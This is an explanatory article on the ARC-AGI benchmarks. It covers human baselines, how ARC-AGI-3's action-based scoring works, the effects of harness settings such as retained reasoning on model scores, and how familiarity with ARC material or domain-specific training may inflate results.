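Most of the figures since July come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The notes-only scores for the two November models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. No model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported 0.26% for GPT-5.4, which ARC Prize later put at 0.20%.

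Systems that run offline on limited hardware have also improved. The winning score on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in the 2025 contest to 91.25% in 2026.

Ten models on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. If they all miss the same puzzle, its demonstrations may suggest a rule other than the intended one, but the total scores don't show which puzzles each model missed.

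### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize often gives the human score as 100%, but this is a group's score, and individuals do worse. For ARC-AGI-2, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept the puzzle if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and 99% of the puzzles had at least one solver.

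The best models therefore probably score well above a typical person on ARC-AGI-1, though the workers and the models were tested on different sets of puzzles. The two people who got nearly all of the original private puzzles right are a small sample and may have been unusually good at them.

### New puzzles with familiar rules

A model can't recall the answer to a puzzle it has never seen, so if it solves one, it must have found some rule that works on the test input. That rule could still be unintended, as some of o3's were on ConceptARC, and hiding the puzzle doesn't prevent this.

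A hidden puzzle can also have a rule that the model has practised. The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a company could cause this. It could have a model invent and solve puzzles in ARC's format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so many hidden puzzles would resemble ones from training. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either incidentally or intentionally.

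Practice of this kind can raise scores substantially. Nishat and colleagues' small language models scored far higher on new puzzles from families they had trained on than on the original evaluation puzzles. A hidden test containing only those families would have made the models seem far more capable than they were.

But familiarity with ARC can also lead a model to the intended rule. Suppose most public puzzles like the made-up one in the first section depend on size, and few depend on a particular colour. A model that has learned this will choose "keep the largest" over "keep the red one", and will usually be right on hidden puzzles by the same designers. But it has learned a habit of ARC's designers, and might do worse on puzzles by someone with different habits.

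### Gemini 3 and the colour code

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, both correctly. Picking two of the ten colour names at random for 3 and 6 would give the right answer about once in 90 tries.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material and recognised the format from grids of numbers alone. It doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzle or solved one by a shortcut. The colour code appears in public software and papers about ARC, so a model could learn it without special training on the puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also reveals little about a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize thinks this general kind of familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but says it is "not precisely sure how much".

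The scores also leave open whether neural networks infer the intended rules or only surface regularities. The winners of the 2025 contest trained a four-billion-weight model on many synthetic puzzles, and it scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The hidden puzzles were still hard for that model, but the same training might help a larger one much more.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays a game instead of relying on demonstrations that someone else chose. The game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the solver can press up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the solver has learned.

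One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the larger GPT-6 model, played it when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added rules for combat, wrote a program to model the patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened on the grid.

Acting can help a solver tell two rules apart. Suppose the player moves left three times and a patrol moves left each time. The patrol might be copying the player or following a fixed route. Both rules fit these moves, just as "keep the largest" and "keep the red one" fit the same three demonstrations. A solver with only a recording of the moves would have to guess, but one playing the game can test the rules by moving right. If the patrol keeps going left, it isn't copying the player.

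Many systems built for ARC-AGI-3 make this testing explicit. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier moves, and use it to plan. Another system, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, makes no further moves until its proposed rule explains the whole recorded history. That check alone wouldn't distinguish the two patrol rules, because both explain the history. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) test hypotheses with short series of moves and keep a list of the hypotheses they have ruled out. They scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the contest's public ranking, without training on the test games.

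A player that explores can test a rule only in situations it can reach, and it may lose a life in some experiments. It also needs to understand a game only well enough to win, so it may keep a wrong rule if no level exposes the error. ARC Prize's designers reduce this risk by giving each game several mechanics and making later levels depend on earlier ones.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions the solver takes, including those it uses to explore. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the solver used, then

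level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating it so that one lucky trick can't raise the score much. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the fifth level has five times the weight of the first.

A solver scores 25% if it finishes every level but uses twice as many actions as people do. It scores 40% if it matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck, since those levels have 6/15 of the weight. ARC Prize stops a solver after about five times the human number of actions, when a completed level would be worth 4%.

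On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, a score of 25% means the solver got a quarter of the answers right, so the two kinds of score can't be compared. The models that scored below 1% in March played the games very badly, but a model could have worked out some of the rules and still scored close to zero.

### Remembering what the rules are

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Testing with these additions cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard set-up.

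OpenAI had found the same effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score. So a low score may mean that a model lost track of what it had learned, even if it could infer the rules.

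For the same reason, the fair comparison for GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78% is Astra's standard score of 62.7%, not its 99.9%. That is still a large improvement in less than two months.

When Astra kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is stronger evidence of good rule inference than a correct grid, because a player with a wrong idea of the rules usually wastes moves. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could win. The finding suggests that the main difficulty for such models is finding and remembering the rules, more than applying them.

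However, only actions in the game count, so Astra could think for any length of time between moves. The cheaper of those two runs cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### Familiarity with the games

Systems can rely less on familiarity with public examples in ARC-AGI-3's hidden games than in ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for each private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which ARC Prize made harder and deliberately different. To check whether two games were too similar, the designers asked whether one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check applies the idea of description length, because two games with a short joint description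 must have a lot in common.

In an early experiment, researchers built a set-up for Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on other games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the score stayed at zero on another. ARC Prize doesn't count results on public games as official scores, partly because a program that replays human moves can get 100% on them.

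A company could still train its models on thousands of invented games of the same type, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls overfitting to the domain. ARC Prize tries to limit the effect by testing general-purpose models with a minimal prompt. But ARC Prize can't see what a company used for training, so it is unclear how much of the rise since March comes from such training.

Each game is a program, so researchers could directly check the rules that Astra wrote down for tu93. They could compare the rules' predictions with what the game does, including in situations that Astra never reached. ARC Prize hasn't reported doing this.
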